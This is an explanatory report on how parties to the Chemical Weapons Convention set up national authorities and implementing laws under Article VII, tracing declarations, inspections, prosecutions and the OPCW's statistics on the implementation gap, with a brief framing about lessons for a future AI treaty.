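# National authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention: the Article VII implementation gap and its lessons for an AI treaty

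## What must each country set up at home under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a 1993 disarmament treaty. It bans the states that join it, called parties, from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they possess. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties.

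Many of the chemicals used in weapons are also used in plastics, dyes and medicines, so a ban that covered only government arsenals would achieve little. Each party must therefore designate a national authority, an office that deals with other parties and with the treaty's Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It must also have implementing legislation, domestic laws that make the Convention's bans and reporting duties binding on people and companies. Nearly every party has designated an authority, but about a third had not reported laws covering even the agreed minimum by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). This shortfall, the Article VII gap, also matters for rules on artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI treaty might need a similar office in every country to track AI chips, data centres and training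 runs.

### The organisation in The Hague

The parties run the Convention through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has three organs under Article VIII.

The Conference of the States Parties (the Conference) is the yearly meeting of all parties, each with one vote. It adopts the budget, reviews compliance and oversees the other two organs. It seeks consensus on matters of substance. If the parties don't reach it, they have a further 24 hours to try, after which two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

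The Executive Council has 41 members. The Conference elects them for two years from five regions, and some seats in each region go, as a rule, to the states with the largest chemical industries. When doubts arise about a party's compliance, the Council consults that party and may ask it to fix the problem by a set deadline. If this does not work, the Council can take the matter to the Conference, and in grave and urgent cases to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

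The Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat) is the permanent staff under a Director-General. Its inspectors check what parties report, and its lawyers review draft legislation for parties that ask. According to the OPCW, the Conference can restrict or suspend a party's rights under the Convention. But nobody can expel a party, and no OPCW organ can enact criminal laws for one.

### Why a treaty between governments needs domestic law

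A treaty binds the governments that join it, but not a company that orders a nerve-agent precursor. The Convention's checks cover private chemical firms as well as government sites, which the OPCW gives as a main reason why national measures matter so much.

An American case shows why the Convention needs domestic law to reach individuals. Prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, who had attacked another person with toxic chemicals, under the Act of Congress that implements the Convention. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) describes the Convention as creating obligations only for states, with no force in American courts unless Congress legislates. The outcome therefore depended on how the Court read the Act. The justices unanimously reversed the conviction (Bettauer, 2014, *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority*).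 Six of them joined an opinion that presumed Congress had not meant the Act to cover a purely local crime.

How the Convention takes effect inside a country depends on that country's legal system. The OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001), a paper by the Secretariat's legal adviser, distinguishes two kinds. In a monist system, national and international law form a single body of law, so a treaty applies directly and prevails over a conflicting statute. In a dualist system, international law governs only conduct between states, and the Convention has no domestic effect until parliament or the administration adopts measures to implement it.

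Monist countries may have almost nothing left to do for some of the Convention's rules, but they still need to legislate criminal penalties. The Convention forbids states to make chemical weapons, but it does not define an offence for individuals, name a court or fix a sentence, so a judge who applied it directly would have no punishment to hand down. Most legal systems also hold that there can be no crime and no penalty without a law. The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by the Director-General, raises these two principles in connection with cooperation between states, where a missing offence in one country's law could stop it from helping another country's prosecutors. The principles apply at least as strongly to prosecutions at home.

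The 1998 note and the 2001 survey differ on whether every country needs a new statute. The note calls the Convention "not self-executing" and makes no exception for monist states. The survey is more careful, and probably more accurate, in saying that a monist country may need no separate act if its penal code and customs rules already cover what the Convention requires. Both papers list three subjects on which most jurisdictions will need specific legislation, which are the prohibitions, the penalties and their application to nationals abroad. For everything else, the form does not matter if the legal system already guarantees the effect that a statute would have. However, a party may never use its own internal law as an excuse for failing to perform the treaty.

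### The duties in Articles VII and VI

The core of the domestic obligation is *Article VII*, which has seven paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 is the heaviest. Each party must adopt the measures necessary to implement its obligations, "in accordance with its constitutional processes", a phrase that leaves the route to the party. Some have passed one comprehensive act, others have amended a string of existing laws, and a few have taken the whole text of the Convention into national law. Three specific duties follow:

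- Under subparagraph (a), the party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything that the Convention forbids a state to do. This includes enacting penal legislation.
- Under subparagraph (b), it must not permit such activity in any place under its control. The OPCW's note of 1998 infers from this a duty to enforce the bans as well as enact them.
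- Under subparagraph (c), it must extend its penal legislation to acts that its nationals commit anywhere in the world. The duty covers natural persons only, so a party need not reach the foreign conduct of its companies.

Countries differ widely in how far they assert jurisdiction over their citizens abroad, so the 1998 note advises them to state expressly in the law that it applies to those citizens. Sweden went beyond what the Convention requires and gave its courts jurisdiction over offenders of any nationality, wherever they acted.

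Paragraph 2 obliges parties to cooperate and to give each other legal assistance. A state often helps with a foreign prosecution only if the act is also a crime under its own law, so a gap in one party's criminal law can hinder prosecutions in another. Paragraph 3 requires parties to give the highest priority to keeping people safe and protecting the environment when they implement the Convention.

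Paragraph 4 requires each party to designate or establish a national authority as the focal point for liaison with the OPCW and other parties. Paragraph 5 requires each party to inform the OPCW of the legislative and administrative measures it has taken, in a report known as an Article VII(5) submission. Paragraph 6 covers confidential information that a party receives from the OPCW, and paragraph 7 commits each party in general terms to cooperate with the organisation and assist the Secretariat.

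Of the seven paragraphs, only paragraph 4 sets a date. A party must notify the OPCW of its national authority when the Convention enters into force for it. Paragraph 1 has no deadline, but the obligations bind from the first day, and according to the 1998 note, some states would need extensive preparation to have their legislation ready by then.

*Article VI*, the second source of domestic duties, confirms that parties may make, trade and use toxic chemicals for purposes that the Convention does not prohibit. In return, paragraph 2 requires each party to adopt the measures necessary to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances from which they are made) serve only those purposes anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.

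This duty is wide because it covers all toxic chemicals, whether or not they appear on a control list. It extends this far because the Convention counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, which waterworks use as a disinfectant, is on none of the lists, but it is a chemical weapon if someone holds it to carry out an attack. Paragraph 2 adds a narrower duty, under which each party must open listed chemicals and certain facilities to international verification.

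### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The Convention's three lists are called schedules, and the substances on them are called scheduled chemicals. The drafters chose them by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority, the NACWC. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous substances, which have few peaceful uses. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts.

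| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin, a nerve agent | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and a precursor of mustard gas | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics and a gas of the First World War |
| Activities to report | Production; transfers, with advance notice | Production, processing and consumption; transfers, yearly | Production; transfers, yearly |
| Export to states outside the Convention | Forbidden | Forbidden, with some exceptions | Only with assurances of permitted use, with some exceptions |
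| International checks | Systematic inspection and on-site instruments | Data monitoring and inspection | Data monitoring and inspection |

Schedule 1 transfers face further limits even between parties. *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) explains that a state that receives such a chemical may not pass it on to a third state. Both sender and recipient must also notify the Secretariat. Verification also covers some plants, which OPCW documents call "other chemical production facilities", that make organic chemicals not on any schedule.

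A declaration is a party's formal report to the OPCW on its relevant chemicals, facilities and trade. Each party must submit its first declaration within 30 days after the Convention enters into force for it, and must then declare its past and expected activities every year. Thirty days is very little time to survey a chemical industry, especially for a government that does not yet have the power to demand figures from companies.

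Inspectors routinely visit declared sites to check whether the declarations are true, and *Article VI* obliges every party to give them access. The Convention also provides for challenge inspections, which can take place at short notice at any facility on a party's territory to resolve concerns about compliance, according to a summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Once a party has requested one, only a three-quarters majority of the Council can stop it, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. But the Secretariat must avoid undue intrusion into legitimate chemical activity and protect the commercial and military information it comes across.

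### The initial and additional measures

"Necessary measures" is too vague a phrase to check anyone against. In 2013 the parties agreed on a more exact yardstick, the seven initial measures. The OPCW's report of 2025 describes them as the minimum for a party with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare:

1. **Definitions.** The law defines chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors and purposes not prohibited, or adopts the Convention's definitions.
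2. **Control of scheduled chemicals.** The government can control these chemicals and obtain the import and export data that it owes the OPCW, with a sanction for anyone who fails to supply them.
3. **Prohibitions.** People and companies may not do what the Convention forbids states to do, and may not make the transfers that it rules out.
4. **Penalties.** Courts can punish those who break the prohibitions.
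5. **Reach over nationals abroad.** The same criminal law follows the party's citizens outside its territory.
6. **Legal basis for regulations.** Ministries have the power to issue the detailed rules that the law needs.
7. **National authority.** The party has designated or established one.

Not all of these appear in Article VII. The control of scheduled chemicals derives from Article VI(2), and Article VII mentions neither definitions nor a power to issue regulations. The list includes those two because a statute works badly without them. Definitions tie the domestic offence to the treaty, and the power to issue regulations lets ministries add the technical rules on production, inspections and confidentiality.

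Definitions are awkward in practice because a state that puts its chemical weapons offence into a general penal code may have nowhere to put a page of chemical terminology. Some states solve this with a clause that gives treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law. If there is no such clause, the Secretariat asks the state how its courts would treat the terms and then makes a judgement.

The Convention also does not specify how severe the penalties must be. Before the treaty took effect, the OPCW's preparatory body circulated a 1996 model law with advice to make penalties severe enough to deter violations. Some states had already drafted laws with sentences of up to life imprisonment.

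Parties that have declarable chemical facilities need more than the seven. The additional measures depend on what a party has on its territory, but they generally include:

- rules that oblige plants to supply the data for declarations, including data on the "other" plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals;
- licences for facilities that produce Schedule 1 chemicals;
- reporting of the production of chemicals on all three schedules, and of the processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals;
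- access for OPCW inspectors, challenge inspections included, and a duty on operators and staff to support them;
- protection of confidential information.

The division between the two lists is imperfect. A challenge inspection can in principle take place in a country with no declared industry, yet the powers inspectors would need there count as additional. Some parties that have reported no declarable plants have adopted such measures anyway. Tanzman and Kellman recommend this on economic grounds, arguing that a country that legislates for a possible future chemical industry gives investors certainty about the rules and has a better chance of attracting one.

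The seven initial measures also differ greatly in how much work they take to adopt. Naming a national authority usually takes one administrative act. A minister's decision and a letter to the OPCW in The Hague may be enough. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), the Convention does not prescribe the authority's structure or its place in government. In a country with little or no declarable industry, the authority can consist of one or two people inside an existing ministry.

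Parliament normally has to approve new crimes, duties on companies to hand over data, and powers to enter private plants. But Pakistan's president gave effect to the Convention by ordinance in 2000, while both houses of parliament were suspended (text reproduced in Derechos 2000). In some legal systems, an administrative measure or an existing penal code covers some of these requirements. For most parties, though, the national authority can exist long before the law does. The 2019 framework even recommends that, before adopting the bill, parties give the authority a legal basis to help advance it.

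## What does a national authority do, and what fails without an up-to-date law?

Without a law to give it powers, a national authority can answer letters from the OPCW, but it cannot require companies to give it information. The example below shows the effect by following one chemical from the factory that makes it to a possible inspection.

Thiodiglycol is an ink solvent and also a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose a company makes 60 tonnes in a year, sells 35 at home and exports 25 to an ink maker abroad. Both countries are parties to the Convention and have national authorities, but only the exporting country has a law that requires companies to report.

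### From the factory to the declaration

Whether a government must declare a plant depends on how much the plant handles in a year. The Convention sets one threshold for declaration and another, usually higher, above which OPCW inspectors may visit routinely. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives these figures:

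| Chemicals | What counts at the plant | Declaration threshold (a year) | Inspection threshold (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing, consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Production, processing, consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors such as thiodiglycol | Production, processing, consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
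| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Production | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The last two rows exclude pure hydrocarbons and explosives. The thresholds for Schedule 1 chemicals are very low. Ordinary production must be declared from 100 grams a year, and production for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, must be declared in any amount.

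At 60 tonnes, the thiodiglycol plant is far above both of its thresholds, so its government must declare it. But the company holds the production figures and has reasons to withhold them, since they would reveal its capacity and customers to competitors, and a declaration may bring inspectors. The law therefore has to let the authority demand the data and set a penalty for refusal. In the United Kingdom, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the 1996 Act requires companies, universities, other bodies and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to provide such data. An authority without this power can only ask for the data. Some companies will answer, but the authority won't know how many others it has missed.

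Companies will also want to know what officials may do with their figures. The Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994) has a system of permits and notifications and a section on secrecy. By July 2025, 127 parties had reported laws that fully protect confidential information, according to the OPCW.

Once the companies have reported, the authority prepares two sets of figures. The first describes each plant above the threshold. The second, called aggregate national data, totals the country's production and trade of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical and breaks the trade down by partner country. This second set depends on figures from many small users whose plants never need a declaration. In the United Kingdom, 253 organisations supplied figures for the aggregate data in 2025, compared with nine that reported Schedule 2 plants and none that reported Schedule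 3 plants.

The authority must send the figures for the past year to The Hague within 90 days after the year ends. Forecasts for the coming year are due at least 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 facilities, and at least 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. The authority needs time to check companies' returns and add them up, so the law, or a regulation made under it, needs to set earlier deadlines for companies. By 21 April 2026, the OPCW had received 72 declarations covering 2025, 42 of them through a secure electronic system (OPCW, 2026).

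### When the two sides' figures disagree

The exporting country in the example declares that it sent 25 tonnes of thiodiglycol to the importing country. The importing country declares nothing, because nobody had to tell its authority about the delivery. The OPCW compares the two declarations and finds a difference of 25 tonnes.

Nobody can tell from the figures alone what caused that difference. The ink maker may have received the whole shipment and used it for ink. Someone may have diverted it on the way, or the exporter may have declared the wrong country. The Secretariat can write to both authorities. The exporting country's authority can order the company to produce its invoices and shipping papers. The other authority has no legal powers. It can telephone the ink maker, if it knows which firm to call, but the firm doesn't have to answer. Customs may have a record of the shipment, but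 the authority depends on the goodwill of other departments too.

Without a reporting law, the ink factory also never appears on the OPCW's list of declared plants. Schedule 2 rules cover consumption, so a factory that uses 25 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year is above both the 1-tonne threshold for declaration and the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. Its government should have declared it, and inspectors should have been able to visit. The exporting country's national data show that the chemical entered the importing country, but not which plant used it.

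Even careful countries produce discrepancies between declared exports and imports, so a discrepancy does not prove that a law is missing. The United Kingdom collects figures on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Suppose British suppliers send 200 kilograms of one of these chemicals to each of 50 firms in a country where importers report only amounts above a tonne. The United Kingdom will declare 10 tonnes of exports and the other country no imports, though every firm has obeyed its own country's law. Discrepancies can also arise when goods leave in December and arrive in January, or when chemicals are traded in mixtures, because the Convention exempts mixtures with a low enough concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical.

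These harmless mismatches make missing laws more damaging. If the OPCW could trust both sides' reporting, a gap of 25 tonnes would stand out and justify a close look. But when dozens of countries cannot count their imports, a gap caused by a real diversion looks much like the others. According to the OPCW, 133 parties had reported laws that fully cover the reporting of Schedule 2 transfers by July 2025 and 11 had reported partial ones, which leaves 49 with no such law on record.

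The exporting and importing countries must both notify the OPCW before a transfer of Schedule 1 chemicals, so an importer's report after the event would come too late. The countries' authorities must know of a planned shipment in advance, which in practice requires a licence. The United Kingdom had one such transfer in 2025, an import, and notified the OPCW in time.

### Inspectors at the gate

The thiodiglycol plant in the exporting country is large enough for a routine inspection. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government gets at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, which may last up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 plants and plants that make other organic chemicals, it gets 120 hours' notice, and the inspection may last up to 24 hours.

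In India every inspection team enters through Delhi, and the government must bring it to the site within 12 hours. The plant's staff then have up to three hours to explain the layout, the safety rules and the areas where they want to restrict access. At a Schedule 2 plant the inspectors check that the declared figures are right, that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present and that nobody is diverting chemicals to forbidden uses. They can follow the material from where the ingredients arrive, through the feed lines and around the outside of the reaction vessels, to storage and waste treatment. They can also ask questions, examine records and request photographs. A visit to a plant that makes other organic chemicals is usually more like a site tour.

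The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the plant and the government's escorts and complete a first report within 24 hours after the inspection ends. A final report goes to the government for comment within 10 days. If an ambiguity remains, the Secretariat raises it with the national authority.

The treaty obliges the government to provide this access, but a company usually owns the site. In India, section 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000 gives the Convention the force of law, and section 19 sets out the inspectors' powers and requires an Indian enforcement officer to accompany them. A government with no such law would have only 48 hours to persuade the owner or find some other power of entry, such as one for workplace safety. If the owner refused, the government would be in breach of the Convention even though the owner had broken no domestic law.

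Fewer parties have laws on access than on trade reporting. By July 2025, 118 parties had reported full powers of access for inspectors and 12 had reported partial ones, according to the OPCW. Some of the difference is harmless, since parties without declarable plants do not have to adopt these measures. But some parties with declarable plants had not reported any such measures.

### What prosecutors need

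Suppose the ink maker resold 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a buyer who wanted it for mustard gas. Under a complete law, prosecutors could use the firm's paperwork to charge it with failing to report or reporting falsely. They could also charge the buyer, and anyone who knowingly helped, with acquiring or developing a chemical weapon.

In the example, prosecutors in the importing country cannot bring the first charge because there was no duty to report. If the country also lacks the criminal prohibitions, they cannot bring the second either and would have to rely on ordinary offences such as poisoning, smuggling or conspiracy. These may be enough once someone has suffered harm, but they are less useful against a person who has only bought the ingredients. An important purpose of the Convention's ban on acquiring and stockpiling is to allow action at that stage.

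A state can close this gap without a special statute by amending its general criminal law. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cites such an amendment, which China adopted in December 2001. The amendment punishes people who illegally make, transport, stockpile or use poisonous substances to endanger public safety, so the police can act before an attack.

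### How the work differs from country to country

The United Kingdom's national authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 one of them reported a Schedule 1 facility and 66 reported producing other organic chemicals on a large scale, down from a peak of 153 in 1998. The department also issued 11 licences to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and two of these licences allowed production. The licences help the government keep the national holding below the Convention's limit of one tonne. Other laws cover import and export licences, and a joint unit in the business ministry handles questions about exports.

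OPCW teams visited five British sites in 2025. Three made other organic chemicals. The remaining two, both at the Porton Down defence laboratory, were the country's small facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and a site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The department must report all this to Parliament every year, which gives outsiders an unusually full view of the authority's work. It also reports that the United Kingdom met every international deadline, and the OPCW's lists confirm this for the main industry declarations.

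India's manual describes another part of the job, escorting inspectors. The escort officer must help the inspection run smoothly and protect the plant's confidential information, and these duties can conflict. A Schedule 2 plant normally has an agreement that sets out where inspectors may go and what they may do. At a plant without one, inspectors may ask to see more than the usual production, storage and waste areas. The escort then checks the request against a model agreement and negotiates how much the inspectors may see. The escort is supposed to take particular care to protect sensitive installations and data unrelated to the Convention. A company may accept foreign inspectors more readily if an official from its own government is there to hold them to their mandate.

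China divides the work among several levels of government. A joint meeting of ministries decides the main questions, and an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles daily work. Provinces have their own implementation bodies, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the country had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025. Britain received 227 from 1997 to 2025, including inspections of former weapons plants and old munitions. An authority like Britain's, with one office writing to a few hundred organisations, would probably struggle with an industry the size of China's.

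For a small state with no declarable industry, the yearly work may consist of reporting a few figures or stating that there are none. The Maldives sent such "nil" declarations for 2024 and 2025. Seychelles declared national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals in 2024 but no plants, which suggests that it imports some of these chemicals without making them on any scale. Even these declarations require someone to find out what was imported. A nil declaration is evidence that there was nothing to declare if importers are legally required to report, but otherwise it may mean only that nobody told the authority anything.

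### Late declarations and missing ones

The OPCW's punctuality figures measure only lateness, which is a separate failing from lack of law. They come from its report on declarations for 2023 and its April 2026 note, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*. The table leaves out nil declarations, which are voluntary.

| Year of activity | Deadline | On time | Late | Total, and date of count |
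|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 March 2024 | 68 | 20 | 88 by 31 December 2024 |
| 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 69 | 21 | 90 by 31 March 2026 |
| 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 66 | Count still open | 66 by 31 March 2026 |

About 77% of the parties that declared activities for 2023 or 2024 did so on time. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gave a higher figure of 83% for 2024, but its count ended on 31 May 2025. This overstated the share that were on time, because it left out seven parties that declared later.

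Most delays are short. Ten of the 14 parties that had filed late by the end of May 2025 did so within 30 days of the deadline. Belgium was one day late, Ireland two, Singapore four and Denmark sixteen. All four declared individual plants, several of them in detail, so they evidently have some way of obtaining data from companies. Their delays were more likely due to a slow return or a shortage of staff. Denmark had warned the Secretariat in advance that it expected difficulties. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year late, but met the deadline for its 2025 declaration.

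Forecasts show much the same pattern. Of the 24 parties that filed forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026, three were late (Belgium, Finland and Serbia). For Schedule 2 and 3 plants, only Belgium and Türkiye were late.

These statistics can easily miss a party with no reporting law. A party that never declares anything is not counted as late, and the OPCW cannot tell from its silence whether it had something to declare. By 31 March 2026, 101 parties had sent declarations for 2024, 11 of which were nil declarations. The other 92 had sent none. Most of them probably had nothing to report, and they had no duty to say so.

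The Secretariat can check some missing declarations against a party's earlier ones. In 2025, according to the OPCW, it contacted eight parties that had declared activities for 2023 but not yet for 2024, and asked whether those activities were still declarable. This method cannot find a plant that no one has ever declared, such as the ink factory in the example. Other countries' trade figures offer the best chance of finding one. A party's first declaration, by contrast, is compulsory, and by May 2025 only Tonga had not submitted one.

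### How the United States held up its own inspections

Even a rich country with a large bureaucracy can join the Convention without the laws to carry it out, as the United States did. It ratified in April 1997, a few days before the treaty entered into force. Congress passed the implementing statute, under which prosecutors later charged Carol Anne Bond, in October 1998. But the statute did not specify which forms a chemical company had to file or how it should receive an inspection team. The Commerce Department issued those rules only at the end of December 1999, about 32 months after ratification.

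The first American declaration had been due by the end of May 1997. Without the statute and the rules, the government could not require private companies to supply the figures it needed to declare its chemical industry in full. The OPCW chooses plants for routine inspection from those declared, so it had no American commercial plants to choose from. Inspections of commercial plants in the United States began only in 2000.

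In the meantime, inspectors visited companies in other countries but not their American competitors. OPCW teams carried out nine inspections of Schedule 2 and 3 plants in the United Kingdom in 1998 and 1999, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Inspectors could still enter the sites where the United States stored and destroyed its chemical weapons during the delay, because the government controlled those sites and could grant access itself.

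The UK Government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for a return to 241 industry inspections a year. Whatever number the parties agree on, other countries receive more of those inspections when one country fails to declare its plants.

### When the law is out of date

A country that passes a complete law can still fall behind, because the treaty's lists of chemicals change. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted two decisions that added chemicals to Schedule 1, the first changes to the schedules since the treaty opened for signature. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

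Changes to the schedules follow a faster procedure than amendments to the treaty, and no party has to ratify them. The Director-General notified all parties of the changes on 10 December 2019, and 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, the changes became binding on all of them. But by July 2025, more than five years later, the changes had taken effect in the domestic law of 82 of the 193 parties, according to the OPCW. Another 12 were still working on the necessary amendments. The remaining 99 had either not made the changes or not told the OPCW whether they had.

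The figure of 99 probably overstates the number of outdated laws. It includes 27 parties with no implementing legislation on record, which have no list to update. Of the other 72, a few may have updated their lists without reporting it. Regions differ widely. Among Western European and other states, 21 parties had the changes in effect and six were pending or unreported, compared with 13 and 38 in Africa.

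How much work a party has to do depends on where its law lists the chemicals. The Secretariat reviewed national laws and drafts after the 2019 decisions and found at least four methods. They differ in who must act when the international list changes:

| How the law refers to the schedules | What an update usually requires |
|---|---|
| It prints them in an annex to the statute | Parliament amends the statute, unless the statute lets a minister replace the annex |
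| It prints them in regulations or administrative directives | A ministry issues a new text |
| It includes the chemicals in a national control list, for example of dual-use goods | The body that keeps the list adds the new entries |
| It refers directly to the schedules in the Convention's own Annex on Chemicals | Nothing, if the reference covers later changes |

Only the last method can work automatically, and only with the right wording. A law that refers to the annex "as amended from time to time" follows changes to the international list, while one that refers to the annex as it stood on the day the law passed does not. If a law mentions the annex without specifying which version applies, a court may have to decide. There is also resistance in some legal systems to letting a decision in The Hague widen a criminal offence without any act of the national legislature.

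Reprinting the whole treaty in a national law does not guarantee that the law stays up to date either. The Australian Act, as passed in 1994, includes the Convention as a schedule, but how well such a law keeps up depends on whether its working sections refer to the printed copy or to the treaty as it changes. China maintains its own list of controlled chemicals and amended it in 2020. A national list takes extra work, but it lets companies and customs officers find every controlled substance in one domestic document. The OPCW's figure of 82 combines parties that amended their laws with parties that did not need to, so it is not clear which method has worked best.

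An outdated list most weakens the rules that depend on it. Suppose a university laboratory makes 200 grams of a newly listed nerve agent to test an antidote. Under an updated law, the laboratory would typically need a licence, and the national authority would have to declare the work. Under the old list, the laboratory needs no licence and does not have to report the work. It could also send a sample to a colleague abroad without telling anyone, even though its country must notify the OPCW before the transfer.

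Even with an outdated list, a national law that copies the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon makes it a crime to produce a new, unlisted nerve agent in order to kill, because the definition depends on purpose. By July 2025, 148 parties had reported that their laws fully define "chemical weapon". But under this definition, prosecutors have to prove what the person intended. With an up-to-date list, it can be enough to prove that the person had the substance without a licence, which is much easier before anyone has used it.

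## How large has the gap been, and how reliable is the count?

By July 2025, 192 of the Convention's 193 parties had designated a national authority, and 130 had reported laws covering all seven initial measures. Twenty years earlier, 147 of 174 parties had an authority and 59 had laws that met the standard then in use.

### The count since 1997

At first the OPCW counted only how many parties had told it of any measures. None of the 87 parties had done so when the Conference first met in May 1997, but 40 of 120 had by November 1998 and 53 of 143 by May 2001. Figures on how much the laws covered begin in October 2002, when 39 of 145 parties had legislation in all the areas the OPCW considered key to enforcement.

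The table combines figures from the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), its *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Twelfth Session* (2007) and the overviews it published in 2024 and 2025.

| Date | Parties | With a national authority | With any measures reported | With laws covering all required areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | 143 | not given | 53 | not given |
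| October 2003 | 154 | 126 | 94 | 51 |
| October 2005 | 174 | 147 | 105 | 59 |
| Late 2006 | 181 | 172 | 112 | 72 |
| August 2007 | 182 | 173 | 120 | 77 |
| *New criteria from here on* | | | | |
| 2013 | 189 | not given | 142 | 107 |
| July 2024 | 193 | 192 | 164 | 128 |
| July 2025 | 193 | 192 | 166 | 130 |

The last two columns both change meaning in 2013. Before then, the column for any measures shows how many parties had made an Article VII(5) submission, and from 2013 it shows how many had reported legislation. The OPCW still counts submissions, but a party can now make one just to say that its measures are yet to come. By July 2025, 184 parties had made at least one submission, 18 more than had reported any legislation.

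The final column changes more. Until 2013 the Secretariat compared every party's law with the same list, whether the country had no chemical plants or hundreds. The list came from the Conference's 2003 action plan and included bans and penalties, application of the law to nationals abroad, controls on chemicals in all three schedules, and a penalty for failing to supply data for declarations. The parties replaced it in 2013 because, according to the OPCW, the criteria were obsolete and ineffective. Since then the Secretariat has checked every party against the seven initial measures and scored the rules for declarable plants separately.

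A country without chemical plants could therefore have failed the old test because it lacked rules on declarations, then passed the new one without changing its law. Other countries may have scored worse, because the new list includes a legal basis for regulations, which the old one did not. The rise from 77 complete laws in 2007 to 107 in 2013 reflects both new legislation and new scoring, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

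The requirement that a party's criminal law cover its nationals abroad appears on both lists in much the same form, so it gives a rough idea of the real trend. The number of parties with such a law was 73 in 2003, 101 in 2007, 122 in 2013 and 132 in 2025. It rose by about seven a year in the first period, between three and four in the second and less than one in the third. The 2025 figure leaves out nine parties with partial rules, but progress has slowed a great deal even if they are added.

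### What growing membership does to the percentages

Between October 2003 and August 2007, 28 states joined the Convention, most of them without implementing laws. The number of parties with reported measures rose by 26, but their share rose only from 61% to 66% because the total number of parties also grew. In its 2007 report, the OPCW called this effect a statistical inaccuracy and recalculated the 2003 share using the 2007 total of 182 parties, which increased the gain from five percentage points to 14.

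This correction goes too far, since it treats states that had not yet joined in 2003 as already failing to comply. A fairer method is to follow the same countries over time, as the OPCW did in 2005. Of the parties that had joined by the time of the action plan, 94 had reported measures in October 2003 and 104 had two years later. The number with a national authority rose from 126 to 140. Of the 19 states that joined after the plan, seven had an authority and only one had reported any measures.

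The OPCW's lists of countries allow the same comparison over twenty years. In October 2005, 27 parties had no national authority, and all have since designated one. At that time, 69 parties had reported no measures. By July 2025, 49 of these had reported at least some legislation, but the other 20 still had none on record. Those 20 include Kenya, Tanzania, Jamaica and Papua New Guinea, all of which had been parties for at least five years by 2005.

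### The position in July 2025

Of the 193 parties, 166 had reported implementing legislation to the OPCW. This legislation covered all the initial measures in 130 parties and only some of them in 36. The other 27 had either reported that they had no legislation yet or sent no information about it. Somalia was the only party without a national authority.

Designating a national authority is one of the seven measures, but a party can't leave the lowest category without legislation. Of the 27 parties with no law on record, 26 had designated an authority.

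The 63 parties with incomplete or missing laws are spread unevenly across the OPCW's five regional groups:

| Region | Parties | All initial measures | Some | None reported | Incomplete or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Western European and other states | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
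| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 130 | 36 | 27 | 63 |

The three Western states are Andorra, Iceland and San Marino. Africa has 27% of the parties but 43% of those with incomplete legislation, and 16 of the 27 parties with no law on record. It was also furthest behind in 2005, when 12% of African parties had complete laws under the old criteria, compared with 14% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 25% in Asia, 63% in Eastern Europe and 77% in the Western group.

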